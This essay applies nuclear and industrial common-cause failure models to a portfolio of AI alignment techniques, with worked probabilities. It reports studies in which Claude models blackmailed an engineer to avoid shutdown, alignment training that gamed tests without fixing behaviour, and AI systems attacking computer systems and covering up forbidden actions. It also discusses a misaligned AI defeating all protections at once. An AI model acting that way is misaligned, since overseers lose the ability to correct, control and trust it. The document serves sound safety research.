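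The other discrepancies weaken the case for the expensive techniques. Dung and Mai recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification because these techniques have the fewest weaknesses. Iterated amplification has two crosses in the table, the same number as the much cheaper representation engineering, but four in the analysis. Scientist AI has one cross and two question marks in the table, but two crosses and one question mark in the analysis.

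### Finding the cut sets

An auditor needs simplifying rules to turn the ratings into cut sets. Here we assume that one working technique is enough, that each condition always defeats every technique marked with a cross, and that a question mark counts as safe.

Capabilities, deception, emergent misalignment, checking and generalisation are each a cut set for the three cheap techniques (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation), because any one of these conditions defeats all three. Collusion is not a cut set, because RLHF takes its ratings directly from people and so survives it. Every condition that defeats RLHF also defeats the other two, so by this screening a funder who already has RLHF gains no protection from adding them.

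For all seven techniques, the place to start is Scientist AI. Its only cross is under cost, so every cut set must include cost, which also defeats iterated amplification. Bad generalisation would then defeat the remaining five. If models generalise well, only deception can defeat representation engineering. Deception also defeats the three cheap techniques but leaves debate standing, so it takes one more condition to finish the job. The minimal cut sets are one pair and four triples:

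```
{cost, generalisation}
{cost, deception, capabilities}
{cost, deception, collusion}
{cost, deception, emergent misalignment}
{cost, deception, checking}
```

No single condition defeats all seven techniques, which is the main benefit of the wider portfolio. Debate, representation engineering and Scientist AI together have the same cut sets as the full seven, so the other four techniques add nothing to that benefit.

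### An illustration with numbers

Nobody has estimated how likely these conditions are, so the following figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that cost has a probability of 0.5, that each of the other conditions has a probability of 0.3, and that all seven are independent. The three cheap techniques survive only if none of their five conditions occurs, so the chance that they all fail is

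1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

That is also the chance that RLHF fails alone. An auditor who treated the three techniques as independent and multiplied their chances of failure would get 0.65.

All seven fail if cost occurs together with either bad generalisation or, when models generalise well, deception and at least one of the four other conditions. The probability is

0.5 × [0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴)] ≈ 0.23.

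The product rule would give 0.09. The wider portfolio is still much safer than the cheap one, but the improvement comes from a few techniques with unusual weaknesses. For example, the probability that representation engineering and Scientist AI would both fail is 0.255, so adding the other five techniques reduces the chance of joint failure by only about 0.025.

The pair that Dung and Mai recommend, debate and representation engineering, has a 0.46 chance of joint failure, compared with 0.51 for representation engineering alone. They write that this combination prevents almost all the failure modes, which is true if the conditions occur one at a time. But if deception occurs along with any of four other conditions, both techniques fail. The pair has an advantage when developers refuse to pay for safety, because its chance of joint failure is still 0.46, whereas representation engineering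 and Scientist AI would both fail with probability 0.51.

### How far the answer moves

The next table repeats the calculation for other readings of the ratings. "Text" means the ratings in the analysis of each technique. The last row uses the more favourable of the two statements about representation engineering. The chance that the three cheap techniques all fail is 0.83 in every row, because none of the disputed ratings are for those techniques.

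| Reading | Minimal cut sets for all seven techniques | Chance that all seven fail |
|---|---|---|
| Table, unclear counts as safe | Cost with generalisation; cost and deception with any one of capabilities, collusion, emergent misalignment or checking | 0.23 |
| Table, unclear counts as failing | Generalisation with any one of cost, capabilities or collusion; deception with cost | 0.33 |
| Text, unclear counts as safe | Generalisation with cost or capabilities; deception with capabilities; deception and cost with any one of collusion, emergent misalignment or checking | 0.31 |
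| Text, unclear counts as failing | Generalisation or deception, with any one of cost, capabilities or collusion | 0.39 |
| Table, unclear counts as safe, representation engineering survives bad generalisation | Cost and deception with any one of the other five conditions | 0.12 |

The highest answer is about three times the lowest, although all the readings use the same study and the same probabilities. In the last row, changing one cross to a tick removes the only pair and nearly halves the chance of joint failure. An auditor with time to check only one rating should probably choose that one.

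The readings also give different results if developers become willing to pay for safety. In the first row, joint failure would be impossible because Scientist AI would always survive, but this result depends entirely on ratings for a system that nobody has built. In the second row, which counts the question marks as failures, the chance of joint failure would still be 0.15.

That is a particular problem for a research funder, because the calculation assumes that every technique will be ready to use. Suppose there is also an independent 0.5 chance that Scientist AI research produces nothing in time. Starting from the first row, this raises the chance that all seven techniques fail from 0.23 to 0.30. Bad generalisation and the failure of that research programme would then form a cut set, even if developers accepted the cost.

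Treating every cross as certain failure, by contrast, can overstate the chance that all seven techniques fail together. Suppose that cost and bad generalisation both occur, ruling out the two expensive techniques, but that bad generalisation defeats each of the other five only half the time. If their failures were independent, all five would fail about 3 per cent of the time, rather than always. They may well not be independent, because several of the techniques would act on the same kind of model. The ratings show which techniques share a weakness, but not how strongly their failures are correlated as a result.

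The conditions may also depend on each other. Intense competition could make developers less willing to pay for safety and lead them to rush alignment training. If bad generalisation occurred only when developers also refused to pay, the probability of both would be 0.3 instead of 0.15. Deception and bad generalisation could also overlap, since a model that behaves well only during training could count under both. This overlap would instead make joint failure less likely, because either condition can help complete a cut set, and at least one of them would occur less often if they tended to occur together.

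A capable AI system might even create several of these conditions itself. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post arguing for combining many techniques, identifies independence between failures as perhaps the weakest assumption in its argument. A powerful misaligned system might break every protection at once, pushing the correlation between failures toward 1. The post responds that the system would not know exactly which protections people had in place. That response is less reassuring for publicly described techniques, since later models can learn about them from their training data.

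### New evidence on generalisation

Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to bad generalisation, more than to any other condition. Experiments from 2026 suggest that how well alignment training generalises depends a good deal on how developers carry it out.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of their alignment training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in these tests they acted as agents, using tools such as email. The researchers think the training did not cover such situations well enough, so the models relied on what they had learned earlier about how AI systems behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved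 more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

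The researchers then tried much less similar training, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Similar gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

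The less successful method may be more instructive for an auditor. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so a funder who looked only at the test scores would have counted the training as a success. Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

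In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that a model's earlier training can change the effect of later alignment training. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave. Two models could then receive identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. Earlier training is therefore a possible coupling factor. If several techniques start from the same model, its earlier training could make them all generalise badly. Changing that training could also fix several of them at once.

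These experiments do not justify changing the crosses to ticks. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. They also do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in other parts of its training. In December, seven months after their results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

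Developers can affect how well training generalises, so an auditor should not use the same probability of bad generalisation for every research programme. In the first reading of the ratings, the chance that all seven techniques fail is 0.23 if the chance of bad generalisation is 0.3, 0.15 if it is 0.1, and 0.35 if it is 0.6. The auditor could also split the condition into narrower claims, such as "training in conversation carries over to work with tools" and "good behaviour in tests carries over to situations unlike the tests". Researchers can test each claim for each technique, and a technique may pass on one and fail on the other.

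## Calculating the chance that all the bets fail

The cut sets for Dung and Mai's seven techniques cover only listed conditions. An audit's fault tree also includes an event for unlisted shared causes, and the auditor has to give that event a probability. Engineers usually estimate it with a parametric model, which represents all the unlisted causes with one or a few numbers. The simplest model uses a single number, β. Its usual formula is accurate for pumps and valves but gives impossible answers for components as unreliable as research bets, so an auditor needs the exact formula.

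### The beta-factor model

Let Q be the total probability that a component fails. The beta-factor model splits Q into two parts:

- the independent part, (1 − β)Q, from causes that affect only that component
- the common part, βQ, from causes that make the whole group fail

According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, the original 1974 β-factor model used failure rates per hour of operation instead of probabilities. In it, a failure can be independent or common, but not both.

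Suppose a plant has two identical pumps and needs only one. Both fail if the common cause occurs or if each pump fails independently, so

P(both fail) ≈ (1 − β)²Q² + βQ.

If Q is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.00000081 and the second is 0.0001. The total is about 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 if the pumps were independent. A shared cause behind only a tenth of each pump's failures makes joint failure about a hundred times more likely. Almost all of the total comes from βQ, so a more accurate estimate of β would improve the answer.

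A third pump reduces the first term to less than a billionth but leaves βQ unchanged. The chance that every pump fails drops by less than 1 per cent, which makes the third pump look almost worthless. This estimate is usually too pessimistic, because some shared causes disable only two of the three pumps. Govardhan Rao and colleagues reviewed 20 models descended from the original and concluded that the original suits systems that need one of two components to work. For systems with more spares, it predicts lower reliability than operators observe.

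### Causes that defeat part of a group

The multiple Greek letter model, introduced in 1983, adds parameters for causes that defeat only some of the components. β becomes the probability that whatever makes one component fail also makes at least one other fail. γ is the probability that a cause shared by at least two components extends to a third, and larger groups need further letters. For a group of three, the probabilities are:

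- Q₁ = (1 − β)Q for a cause that defeats one particular component alone
- Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q for a cause that defeats one particular pair
- Q₃ = βγQ for a cause that defeats all three

The factor of one half appears because each component belongs to two pairs. If γ is 1, every shared cause makes the whole group fail, and the model reduces to the beta-factor model.

Suppose the records for groups of three valves contain 113 failure events. One valve failed in 108 of them, two failed together in 3, and all three failed together in 2. That makes 120 valve failures, of which 12 had a shared cause, so β is 0.1. Six of those 12 occurred when all three valves failed, so γ is 0.5. If Q is 0.001, the two models give these answers:

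| What the system needs | Chance of failure, beta-factor model | Chance of failure, multiple Greek letter model |
|---|---|---|
| One working valve of three | 0.00010 | 0.00005 |
| Two working valves of three | 0.00010 | 0.00013 |

The beta-factor model doubles the risk in the first row, because it treats causes that disable two valves as though they disabled all three. It understates the risk in the second row, where losing two valves is enough to defeat the system, because it leaves out the many ways of losing just two.

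The alpha-factor model starts from events instead of component failures. If n_k is the number of events in which exactly k components of a group of m fail from one cause, then

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m).

For the valves, α₁ is 0.956, α₂ is 0.027 and α₃ is 0.018. Shared causes account for about 4 per cent of the events but 10 per cent of the valve failures, because each shared event disables more than one valve. An analyst who used the share of events as β would therefore underestimate the risk by more than half.

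Analysts can calculate alpha factors directly from a list of incidents, so the model suits industries that keep good records. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that American nuclear risk assessments mostly use either alpha factors or multiple Greek letters. They also describe a newer version of the model that has a separate set of alpha factors for each type of cause. When an electric pump fails to start, the overall chance that a second pump has failed with it is about 1.1 per cent. The chance is 1.5 per cent if the cause is a design fault, 1.9 per cent if it is human error and 3.5 per cent if it is environmental.

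The NRC investigated this version for use in reviewing incidents, where investigators often know why the first component failed. The reason for a failure matters in research too. If a programme ends because its leader leaves, the others may be unaffected, but if it ends because AI capabilities grew faster than expected, several others may also be at risk. However, to get enough events for each cause, analysts have to combine records from dissimilar components, and Ma and colleagues currently prefer factors that distinguish types of component rather than causes.

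The beta-factor model is enough for a pair of components, or when the evidence supports only one number. For groups of three or more, the multiple Greek letter model is worth its extra parameters if someone can estimate how often a shared cause affects only part of the group. Alpha factors are worth using when there is a record of past events to count. Few research funders have one, so they will usually do better using β for causes that could affect every bet and separate fault tree entries for causes that could affect only some.

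### Screening values and staggered tests

Before estimating any parameters, analysts often use a cautious screening value to find out which component groups matter. They multiply Q by this value and enter the result in the fault tree. If the group still contributes little to the total risk, they can keep the screening value and spend their time on other groups.

For a system that needs only one of its two components to work, the NRC's guidance gives a screening value of 0.10 if staff test both components at the same time and 0.05 if they stagger the tests. If Q is 0.001, the chance of a common-cause failure is 0.0001 with simultaneous tests and 0.00005 with staggered tests.

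Staggering tests helps because standby equipment can stay broken until somebody tries to use it. If staff test two standby pumps on the same day once a month, a fault that disables both can stay hidden for up to a month, and for about two weeks on average. If they instead test the second pump two weeks after the first, they test one of the pumps every two weeks. The fault then stays hidden for about a week on average, provided that staff check the second pump as soon as they find the first one broken. This halves the time that both pumps are out of action together, without adding any tests.

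The testing schedule also affects how analysts use alpha factors. For a pair of components, the probability that both fail from a shared cause is α₂Q with staggered tests and 2α₂Q/(α₁ + 2α₂) with simultaneous tests. If α₂ is 0.05, these probabilities are 0.05Q and about 0.095Q, close to the two screening values. An analyst who borrows a factor should therefore check which schedule its formula assumes.

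A research funder could stagger reviews in the same way. If three teams use the same base model and each checks it for hidden flaws once a year, checks four months apart would reveal a shared flaw sooner than three checks in the same month. The benefit depends on the teams telling each other what they find while there is still time to change their plans. Staggering does not help against a cause that ends a programme, such as loss of funding, so the halved screening value has no general equivalent in research.

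Common causes can also dominate the risk in a larger system with many cut sets. An auxiliary feedwater system, for example, supplies water to a reactor's steam generators when the main supply stops. Suppose that cut sets with common-cause events account for 93 per cent of the probability that this system is unavailable. An analyst who ignored common causes would count only the other 7 per cent and understate that probability about fourteenfold.

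### Where the usual formula breaks down

Now take three research bets, each with a 0.7 chance of failing, in a portfolio that needs only one success. If the bets are independent, they all fail with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. If β is 0.1, the engineers' formula gives

(0.9 × 0.7)³ + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.250 + 0.070 = 0.320.

Each bet is as likely to fail as before, and a shared cause that defeats all the bets at once can only make joint failure more likely. The apparent decrease in the chance of joint failure therefore cannot be real.

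The mistake is cubing 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7), which is the chance that the common cause does not occur *and* a given bet fails anyway. The common cause does not occur with probability 0.93, and each bet then fails with probability 0.63/0.93, or 0.677. Cubing 0.63 multiplies by 0.93 three times, but it should be included only once because the common cause is a single event. In the two-pump example, the probability that the common cause does not occur is 0.9999, so including it twice makes no visible difference.

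The exact formula deals with the common cause first. Let c be the probability of the common cause, and q the probability that a bet fails for its own reasons when the common cause does not occur. The common part of Q is still

c = βQ.

A bet succeeds only if it escapes both the common cause and its own causes of failure, so

1 − Q = (1 − c)(1 − q),

which gives

q = 1 − (1 − Q)/(1 − c).

All *n* bets fail if the common cause occurs, or if it does not occur and every bet fails for its own reasons:

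P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

For the three bets, c is 0.07 and q is 0.677, so the chance that all three fail is 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.677³, or 0.359. The table gives results for portfolios of different sizes in which each bet has a 0.7 chance of failing.

| Number of bets | Independent | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.203 | 0.379 |
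| 10 | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.351 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.070 | 0.350 |

### What β does to a portfolio

A β of 0.1 makes joint failure a hundred times more likely for the two pumps, but only about 5 per cent more likely for the three bets. Two reliable pumps almost never fail together by chance, so even a rare shared cause accounts for most of their joint failures, whereas three risky bets have about a one in three chance of all failing even without a shared cause. For a funder with only a few such bets, each bet's own chance of failing therefore matters more than a small β.

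Larger portfolios are more sensitive to β. With ten bets, the same β of 0.1 triples the chance of joint failure, from 0.028 to 0.089. The shared cause accounts for more than half of that chance in portfolios of seven or more bets, or of two or more if β is 0.5.

The chance of joint failure cannot fall below βQ, which is 0.35 when β is 0.5, however many similar bets are added. Going from three bets to ten lowers the chance from 0.451 to 0.351, and a hundred more would lower it by only about 0.001.

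The funder could instead spend the money on addressing the shared cause. It could separate the bets so that the cause can defeat each one only independently of the others, or it could remove the cause, which would also make each bet more likely to succeed. The next table compares both options with adding a fourth bet to the original three.

| Change to a portfolio of three bets | Chance of joint failure if β starts at 0.1 | Chance of joint failure if β starts at 0.5 |
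|---|---|---|
| None | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| Add a fourth similar bet | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| Separate the bets | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| Remove the cause | 0.311 | 0.156 |

If the options cost the same, the fourth bet is the best purchase when β is 0.1 and the worst when β is 0.5. At 0.5, removing the common cause reduces the chance of joint failure by almost two thirds. Someone has to identify the cause before it can be removed, whereas separation can work even against causes that nobody has identified.

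### Fitting the formula to a real portfolio

A real audit will have named some shared causes already. If so, the auditor should take them out of Q before applying β to what remains. Suppose three bets each have a 0.7 chance of failing, and this includes a 0.2 chance that models recognise the teams' tests, which would defeat all three. If that does not happen, each bet fails with probability

1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625.

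Now suppose β is 0.1 for the remaining causes. Then c is 0.0625, q is 0.6, and all three bets fail with probability 0.265 if the models do not recognise the tests. The total chance of joint failure is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.265 = 0.412.

An auditor who forgot to reduce Q from 0.359 to 0.265 would count part of the risk from the tests twice and get 0.487.

A cause may also threaten only part of the portfolio. Suppose two of the three bets share a benchmark, with a β of 0.5 between them, and the third is independent of both. The first two fail together with probability 0.538, so all three fail with probability 0.538 × 0.7 = 0.377. If the auditor put all three in one group with the same β, that probability would be 0.451.

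Bets rarely have equal chances of failing, so the exact formula needs a small change. The auditor chooses one value of c for the group, calculates q separately for each bet, and multiplies the results together in place of qⁿ. Suppose three bets have failure probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a common cause with probability 0.1 would defeat them all. They all fail with probability 0.337, compared with 0.315 if they were independent. Because the common cause defeats every bet, its probability can't exceed the failure probability of the safest one.

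If the portfolio needs more than one success, the auditor replaces qⁿ with the probability that too many bets fail from independent causes. A portfolio that needs two successes from three bets, each with a 0.7 chance of failing, fails with probability 0.784 if the bets are independent, 0.772 if β is 0.1 and 0.712 if β is 0.5. Coupling lowers the chance of failure here because two successes are unlikely unless the bets tend to succeed together.

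Some kinds of failure may have a higher β than others. IEC 61508, an international safety standard that covers electronic control systems, allows for this by using one value for dangerous failures that a system's self-tests detect and another for those they miss. Govardhan Rao and colleagues give its formula as

λ_CC = βλ_DU + β_Dλ_DD,

where λ_CC is the rate of common-cause failures, and λ_DU and λ_DD are the rates of undetected and detected dangerous failures.

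A funder could likewise separate failures that a team recognises from false successes. Suppose each bet has a 0.5 chance of failing visibly, with a β of 0.1, and a 0.2 chance of false success, with a β of 0.8 because all the teams use the same tests. The common part is then 0.05 + 0.16, or 0.21. False successes make up less than a third of the failures but contribute about three quarters of the common part.

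### Reading β correctly

When components are reliable, β is close to the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. For the two pumps, that chance is about 0.101 when β is 0.1. For research bets, β and this chance are very different. If each bet has a 0.7 chance of failing and β is 0.1, the chance that a second bet fails given that the first has failed is 0.71, compared with 0.7 if they shared no cause of failure.

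A modest change in the conditional chance can therefore correspond to a large β. Suppose a reviewer thinks that if one bet fails, the chance that another fails rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The chance that both fail, J, is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. Solving the exact formula for two bets gives

c = (J − Q²)/(1 − 2Q + J),

so c is 0.07/0.16, or 0.4375, and β is 0.625. By this model, ten such bets would all fail with probability 0.44, although the product rule gives 0.028. If the reviewer had said 0.75 instead, β would be about 0.4 and the ten bets would all fail with probability 0.28.

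An auditor also cannot simply use a β from reactor data. O'Connor and Mosleh note in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* that the alpha-factor model depends on an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures. Analysts who use such ratios assume that an average from many systems still holds when they combine it with the failure rate of one system. A β of 0.1 implies a shared cause with a probability of 0.01 per cent for a pump with a Q of 0.001, but 7 per cent for a research bet with a Q of 0.7, and nothing in the pump data supports the 7 per cent figure.

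The model also cannot describe bets that tend to fail in opposite circumstances, because β cannot be negative. If the reviewer thought that one bet's failure made the other more likely to succeed, the formula would give a negative c, and the auditor would have to enter the opposing assumptions in the fault tree instead.

Opinions about pairs of bets also don't determine the chance that every bet in a large group fails. The figure of 0.44 for ten bets assumes that all the dependence comes from a cause that defeats every one of them. If the bets instead vary together in difficulty, each pair could have the same conditional chance of 0.8 while all ten failed together much less often.

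## Estimating the parameters with little or no failure data

When a funder already backs three research bets that each have a 0.7 chance of failing, adding a fourth similar bet is a good use of money if β is 0.1 and a poor one if β is 0.5. No research funder has enough failures on record to tell which value is closer to the truth. Nuclear analysts have decades of records, and their methods show what data a funder would have to collect and how much even a well-supported estimate depends on judgement.

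### How nuclear analysts count failures

When equipment fails, American plants describe the event in written reports. Analysts then code the event for the NRC's database, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains. They choose the cause from a list of 16, which includes design errors, wear and poor maintenance, and the coupling factor from a list of 11.

Reports often don't make clear how many components failed. Suppose one of three pumps fails and an inspector finds a second badly worn. The analyst might judge that in an emergency there was a 0.7 chance of losing only the first pump and a 0.3 chance of losing both. An impact vector records this judgement as the probabilities that zero, one, two or three pumps failed, here (0, 0.7, 0.3, 0). Adding up the vectors for many events gives the counts used to estimate the alpha factors. To use an event from a plant with two pumps in an estimate for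 three, the analyst also has to guess whether a third pump would have failed.

Counts alone mislead when events are rare. If all four pumps in a group have never failed together, the count is zero, but the risk is not. Analysts therefore start with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data, and update it:

expected α_k = (n_k + s·t_k)/(N + s).

Here n_k is the number of events in which exactly k components failed, N is the total number of events, t_k is the prior estimate of α_k, and s is the weight of the prior, measured in events. If s is 10, the prior counts for as much as ten recorded events.

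The choice of prior can matter more than the data. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, discuss a group of four components with 36 recorded failure events. Only one component failed in each of 35 events, and two failed in the other. If the prior probability that all four fail in a given event is 0.5 per cent, and the prior has the weight of ten events, the updated probability is about 0.1 per cent. If the prior instead treats one, two, three and four failures as equally likely, and has the weight of four events, the updated probability is 2.5 per cent, more than twenty times as high. Troffaes and colleagues call such variation "somewhat alarming" and recommend using a set of reasonable priors and reporting the lowest and highest results.

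### Causes, component types and a shrinking record

The NRC estimates that an electric pump's failure is more likely than average to disable a second pump when it comes from a design fault, a human error or, above all, an environmental cause. The average is lower because it also includes faults inside the component and a miscellaneous group, which seldom spread. Across all types of equipment, Ma and colleagues put the priors for faults inside a component at about half the general figure. A worn-out pump is therefore weaker evidence about the pump beside it than one that failed from heat or debris.

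The priors also vary by component type. Compared with the general figure, those for pumps are 40 to 70 per cent lower, and those for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher. A figure from one part of a reactor can be several times too high or too low for another, so there is little justification for applying reactor figures to a research portfolio.

Even this record now gains few new events. Analysts counted 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020, a fall of about 90% in the annual rate. Complete common-cause failures, the most severe class in the database, fell from 25 to 2. This is good news for reactor safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become harder to make and may need a new method.

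Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, find further problems with the estimates by cause. The database allows one cause per event, although most failures have several. In an example from the NRC's coding guide, a steam leak makes a room humid, and a pump there fails because moisture gets into its control cabinet, which maintenance workers had not sealed. The cause could be classed as environmental, as human, or as a manufacturing flaw if one made the pipe leak. Coders usually record the condition closest to the failure, in this case the humidity.

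Different records of the same event can also list different causes. One common-cause record lists a construction or installation error, while the records for the two individual failures list an inadequate procedure. The category for unknown causes contains only two common-cause events but about 438 independent failures, perhaps because coders spent more time investigating the common-cause events. The data may therefore understate how likely failures with unknown causes are to spread.

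Splitting thin data by system and cause also leaves very wide uncertainty. About a quarter of the entries have an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that the 95th percentile is more than 20 times the median. Wishart and colleagues regard such parameters as undetermined and suggest replacing them with estimates from another method, such as expert elicitation. A research funder with little or no failure data would need such a method from the start.

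### Scoring a design against a checklist

New equipment has no failures to count, so engineers often score its design instead. In Humphreys' 1987 method, an analyst grades eight features of the design, operation and environment from A (worst) to E (best). Each grade carries points, which Humphreys set by expert judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a version for digital control systems in which β is the total points divided by 51,000. β then ranges from 0.001 for eight Es to 0.3 for eight As.

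Annex D of IEC 61508-6, part of the international standard on electronic safety systems, has a similar method with 37 yes-or-no questions. They cover eight kinds of defence:

- physical separation
- diversity and redundancy
- complexity and maturity of the design
- analysis and feedback from past failures
- procedures
- training and safety culture
- control of the environment
- environmental testing

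Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into β. β ranges from 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic unit that makes decisions, and from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The table has few steps, so an engineer can add a real defence, such as better separation, without changing β.

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) compared such values with experience. Working for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They spent three to five days with each operator's specialists, going through the notifications to check whether similar components had failed from one cause at about the same time. The table shows five of their seven equipment groups and includes only dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test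 or an emergency.

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Failures in common-cause events | β in the 2013 industry handbook | β proposed after the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The proposed values are more than double the handbook's in all seven groups, and all exceed the 10 per cent maximum in Annex D. Earlier figures for the industry came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. A later edition, the *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), gives updated values based on a much larger set of field data.

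The SINTEF values also involve judgement. For level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, the reviewers found 41 single failures and three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing the 13 common-cause failures by all 54 failures gives a β of 0.24. Counting each common-cause event as two failures gives 0.13. A third formula, which allows for the size of each group, gives 0.18 if every group had nine transmitters, but the records did not show the group sizes. Results also varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause events for certain equipment.

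*Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the Annex D method often gives overly cautious values that lead to unnecessary safety features. Both findings can be right if the checklist suits some industries better than others. Govardhan Rao also found that most common-cause failures in historical railway safety events came from operations, whereas the standard emphasises design.

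A funder could write a checklist for research, but nobody has the failure data to decide how many points each answer should get. The maximum values of β in the older checklists would not carry over either, since even a modest link between two risky bets can imply a β twice Humphreys' maximum. A research checklist can still help rank portfolios, since a set of bets that share a base model, a benchmark and an evaluator is probably more coupled than one that shares only a funder.

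### Learning from abandoned research

A funder's own record of failed projects is the most relevant evidence. Suppose three earlier lines of research failed. Two failed because they relied on the same benchmark, which turned out not to predict how models behave in use, and the third ended when its leader left. Two of the three failures had a shared cause.

A uniform prior treats every value of β from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After two shared failures out of three, the probability density of β is proportional to β²(1 − β). The mean is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6, and a 90 per cent interval is about 0.25 to 0.90. Even with thirty failures, twenty of them shared, the interval would be roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

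The prior has a large effect here too. If an auditor started from a mean of 0.1, as for many pumps and valves, and gave it the weight of ten failures, the updated mean would be 0.23, with an interval of about 0.07 to 0.44. Following Troffaes and colleagues, the auditor could instead give the prior a weight of two and let its mean take any value from 0 to 1. The updated mean would then lie between 0.4 and 0.8.

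The calculation also overstates the evidence because it counts the three failures as separate observations, although the two that shared a benchmark were one event. With one shared event and one single failure, the same method gives a range of 0.14 to 0.86 for the share of events that have a common cause.

Choosing which failures to count is also difficult. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that estimates a separate common-cause factor for each coupling factor. The denominator includes only failures that could have spread through that coupling factor. A funder who wants to know how often a flawed benchmark causes several projects to fail should likewise look only at projects that shared a benchmark with others.

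Memory is a poor guide to why projects failed. People remember a cluster of failures better than scattered ones, and a team may prefer to blame a field-wide problem rather than its own mistakes. Funders can reduce both problems by recording causes when a project closes, allowing more than one cause per project, and having two people code each case separately. Such a record would take little effort to start, but years to become useful.

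### Asking experts

Until then, most of the evidence will be expert opinion. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow and to stay close to the first number they hear. They also give too little probability to "everything else" when a list of causes is incomplete. This is a particular problem for β, which covers exactly the causes that nobody has listed. Researchers may also have a stake in the answer, since a team applying for a grant has reason to call its approach independent.

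The wording of the question matters a great deal because some probabilities are easier to judge than others. If β is above about 0.35, separating the three bets reduces the risk of joint failure more than adding a fourth. At that threshold, a second bet has a 0.74 chance of failing if the first has failed, compared with 0.70 if the two are independent. Few people can reliably tell 0.70 from 0.74. An auditor could instead ask for the probability that some unlisted cause would defeat all three bets. The threshold is then about one in four, which is easier to judge.

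A careful elicitation would go roughly as follows. Each expert sees the same description of the bets and list of known causes, then writes down low, central and high estimates, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's. The group discusses the reasons, and each expert revises their estimates in private. The auditor also asks some questions with known answers, such as how earlier projects ended, to see how often the experts' ranges contain the truth. Finally, each expert says how many failed projects would count as much evidence as their original opinion. That number is s, the weight of the prior in the updating formula.

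The auditor should keep the individual answers as well as the average. If five experts say 0.1 and five say 0.7, the average of 0.4 matches nobody's view and hides a disagreement that the funder needs to resolve. Agreement is weak evidence if all the experts trained in the same few laboratories, because they may share the mistaken assumption that would make the bets fail. Some of the experts should therefore come from outside the field.

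### Measured agreement between AI models

Researchers have measured one kind of dependence directly, by testing whether different AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards, Helm, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and one on HuggingFace, where 349 models had answered 12,032. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on Helm and 42 per cent on HuggingFace, on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 and 13 per cent.

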